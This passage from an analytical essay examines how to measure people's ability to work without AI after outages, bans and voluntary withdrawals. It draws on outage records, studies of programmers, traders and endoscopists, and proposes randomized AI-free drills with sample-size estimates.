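The return to AI after an outage can also slow down before a jump in delegation, as it does in Brock and Durlauf's model with the stronger imitation. But in a society that already delegates most of its work, the same improvement in AI speeds up recovery. When AI's advantage bh rises from 0 to 0.2, the recovery rate in that society rises from 0.61 to 0.76. A slow return to AI could therefore warn of a coming jump, but return times after the jump would give no cause for alarm.

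Both calculations assume that people reconsider whether to delegate, and a two-hour outage hardly makes them do that. An assessor who reopens the AI afterwards is following the same habit as before. An interruption of several weeks would be a better test, because she might find another way to work in that time.

Only fallback measures what people can do by themselves, but its speed also needs careful interpretation. In a three-hour outage, staff can find the old forms, share out the urgent cases and phone the colleague who remembers the old process, but they can't relearn how to assess claims. An office might do all this quickly even if its skills were close to collapse, just as the ball rolls back quickly when pushed up the steep side of the trough. The level at which output and accuracy settle while the AI is still off is a better guide to skill. To learn how fast skill itself recovers,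 an analyst would need months of tests after a loss of staff.

### What the outages have shown

Repair is the best documented of these recoveries, because providers publish accounts of their failures. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted much of its cloud computing in Virginia, and restoring everything took about 15 hours. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file caused failures across Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, including ChatGPT's. According to Cloudflare, most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours, and everything was working after less than six.

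Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* that news coverage of the Cloudflare outage highlighted how much workers relied on AI. But the companies' accounts describe servers and don't report how much work their customers' staff got done. The Amazon failure also disrupted shops, payment apps and office software, so a claims office that stood idle that day may have done so more because it lost access to its files than because it lost its AI.

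AI companies have many failures of their own. ChatGPT had problems for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a register of outages from January 2025 to mid-October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions lasting between one and 24 hours at 17 developers of AI models, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, these disruptions lasted 3.6 hours, and each developer had one about every 16 days.

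Wu used the register to study people who write automated trading programs for blockchains, which are public ledgers of transactions. These ledgers record when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade, so the two activities can be studied separately. An eight-hour outage cut the number of accounts releasing new programs on the Ethereum blockchain to 67 per cent of normal on the same day. The number was at 66 per cent two days later and rebounded on the third day after the outage. Programs already running traded as usual.

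During hours when OpenAI's service was down, releases of new programs fell to 68 per cent of normal, but this doesn't show that developers without AI are two thirds as productive. If nothing else had changed, eight such hours would have left the day's total at about 89 per cent. Much of the day's loss must therefore have come outside the OpenAI outage hours or from failures at other providers, although the daily figure counts accounts and the hourly one counts programs. Wu thinks the delays reflect the several days developers spend writing and testing a program. The rebound suggests that developers finished some of the delayed programs once the AI was back, which is return rather than fallback. The ledger also doesn't record which AI service a developer used or whether anyone switched to a competitor.

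As the programs that kept trading show, an outage tests only the tasks for which people need AI at that moment, which limits every outage study. If an AI wrote the software that sorts an insurer's claims, that software will keep sorting them through an outage, even if nobody at the company could now rewrite it. The insurer would then seem unaffected.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news. This is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news. We can infer little from it about whether they could do so without ChatGPT, because a trader who waits for the service to return may still be able to read a company report. Lower volume could also mean fewer bad trades.

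Wu cites one result that goes against the expectation that AI weakens people's ability to work without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents who had an AI assistant. Agents who had used it for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, which suggests that they had learned from it. The assistant only suggested replies, so the agents kept practising by dealing with customers themselves. An assessor who forwards whole claims to an AI doesn't get that practice.

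### A ban and a four-day withdrawal

A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority moved against it on 31 March 2023. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used daily records of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output among Italian users with the change elsewhere in Europe. For a short time, less experienced Italians produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study found no significant overall effect on output, apart from a fall in the number of reported problems that programmers marked as solved.

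A year earlier, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) had reported that Italian users' output fell by about 50 per cent for two business days after the ban and then returned to normal. The summary of the later paper, which replaces this one, includes neither the deep shock nor the unusually fast recovery. If the choice of data and comparison can remove the shock, analysts should be wary of small differences in the speed of recovery.

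Even taken at face value, the 2023 recovery would be ambiguous. The earlier paper also found that Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some programmers may have returned to normal because they had regained access to ChatGPT. In that case, the recovery measured their attachment to it. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have lost a skill by relying on it.

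Oh and colleagues studied people who gave up AI voluntarily. They asked frequent users in South Korea, including students, a junior developer and an English teacher, to go four consecutive working days without language models. Ten people completed the study and wrote 200 diary entries. Some postponed tasks until they could use AI again, or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards, for instance by sending emails in imperfect English. Several had forgotten how long their work takes without AI, and one described himself as a developer who couldn't even catch a bug.

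The diaries also show how fallback can improve. Participants disliked asking other people for help because AI had made it seem like an imposition, but some who asked found people more helpful than the AI. One thought colleagues would discuss things more if the withdrawal lasted a year. Many also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

The study has clear limits as a measure of recovery. Oh and colleagues did not measure output or errors, so we cannot tell whether participants coped better on the fourth day than on the first. Participants could also avoid the hardest cases. One said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

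### Doctors without their AI

The clearest measurement of unaided skill comes from medicine, although it involved no outage. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients examined without AI. Park and colleagues estimated a forgetting rate from this 21 per cent relative decline.

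If every patient counts as an independent case, a gap of six percentage points is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other changes at the centres could have contributed. It also did not measure recovery, because the doctors kept using AI with other patients throughout.

To measure recovery, the centres would have to withdraw the AI completely and track the detection rate as it rose again. With about 216 unaided examinations a month, each monthly rate would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, almost half of the loss. The researchers would probably see whether detection returned to its old level within a year, but they could not tell whether it took two months or four.

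### Why outages are hard to compare

An analyst who wants to show that recovery is slowing needs several outages that are similar in almost everything but date. Similar length matters most, because length affects whether people wait or work by hand. An assessor who expects the AI back within an hour may sensibly wait, and the office will seem unable to work without it although its staff are capable. In a two-day outage, the same assessor would start working by hand. If providers got better at repair, people would have more reason to wait, and fallback to manual work would seem to get worse without any loss of skill.

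People can also switch to a rival service. If five sixths of the assessors who lost their AI opened another company's chatbot within three hours, the shortfall would shrink from 60 to 10 per cent, and the rate of 0.60 would measure only how fast they switched. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had trouble, and some observers suspected that users leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. When shared infrastructure such as Cloudflare fails, people have fewer rivals to switch to, but the office also loses other software it needs.

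The time of day also affects the result. The Cloudflare outage began at 12.20 p.m. in Berlin and 6.20 a.m. in New York, and most traffic was flowing again by 9.30 a.m. New York time. An insurer with offices in both cities would have recorded an afternoon of lost work in Germany and almost none in the United States. Researchers therefore have to compare output with the same hours in ordinary weeks, but for an outage on the last day of a quarter, there may be no comparable ordinary week.

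These differences determine how many outages an analyst needs. Suppose they make the logarithm of the measured recovery rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6. Detecting a halving of the true rate with the error rates used earlier then takes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5² / (ln 2)² ≈ 6.4

or seven outages in the early period and seven in the late one. If the standard deviation is 1, the analyst needs 26 in each. This is still far less demanding than 74 recovery times per window. However, many of the disturbances in Wu's register will have fallen at night or affected only part of a service, and a firm may meet very few that are long, complete and in working hours. Even the study of used electric cars had only five return times.

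### AI-free drills

A firm could avoid most of these problems by deliberately switching off its own AI. Netflix has long tested repair in a similar way, using a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its servers at random during working hours. To test fallback, an insurer could randomly pick ten of its twenty assessors to work without any AI for two days, while the other ten handle similar claims with it. Comparing the two groups removes the effects of weekday and season. Telling everyone beforehand how long the test will last removes the temptation to wait for the AI to return, and blocking rival services prevents assessors from switching to them.

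Drills can measure the level of unaided skill cheaply. Suppose the share of claims that staff settle properly without AI falls from 80 to 70 per cent between one year's drill and the next. To detect this with the usual error rates, each drill needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 230

claims, or 23 for each of the ten assessors. (More would be necessary if the assessors differed a lot, since claims settled by the same person are not independent.) Estimates of the recovery rate would take more drills, but fewer than the number of natural outages. If similar conditions cut the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25, the number of drills in each period would fall from seven to about two, provided the firm already knew how much its results usually vary.

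The length of a drill determines which kind of fallback it tests. A one-morning drill shows whether staff can find the forms, while a two-day drill shows how well they assess claims and perhaps whether they start asking each other for help. Only a drill of several months could show how fast lost skill comes back, and an insurer is unlikely to run one unless it has already decided to employ more people.

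Drills also give staff practice, and in simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures preserve skill. If the same ten people took part every quarter, their scores might improve while everyone else's declined, so the insurer should draw a new group each time. It could instead rotate all its staff through the drills to give everyone the practice, but the results would then describe a firm that practises, and a regulator should not apply them to firms that don't.

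A single firm's drill leaves the rest of the economy untouched. During those two days, garages still send their estimates, the software company still answers the phone, and colleagues with AI can take the urgent cases. Ecologists who clear a small patch of vegetation have the same difficulty, because surrounding plants reseed it. If AI failed at every insurer at once, they would all be looking for the same few retired assessors. Industry-wide drills could test this. Britain's financial authorities already hold one every two years, in which banks rehearse a major disruption together, and they could add a scenario in which nobody has AI.
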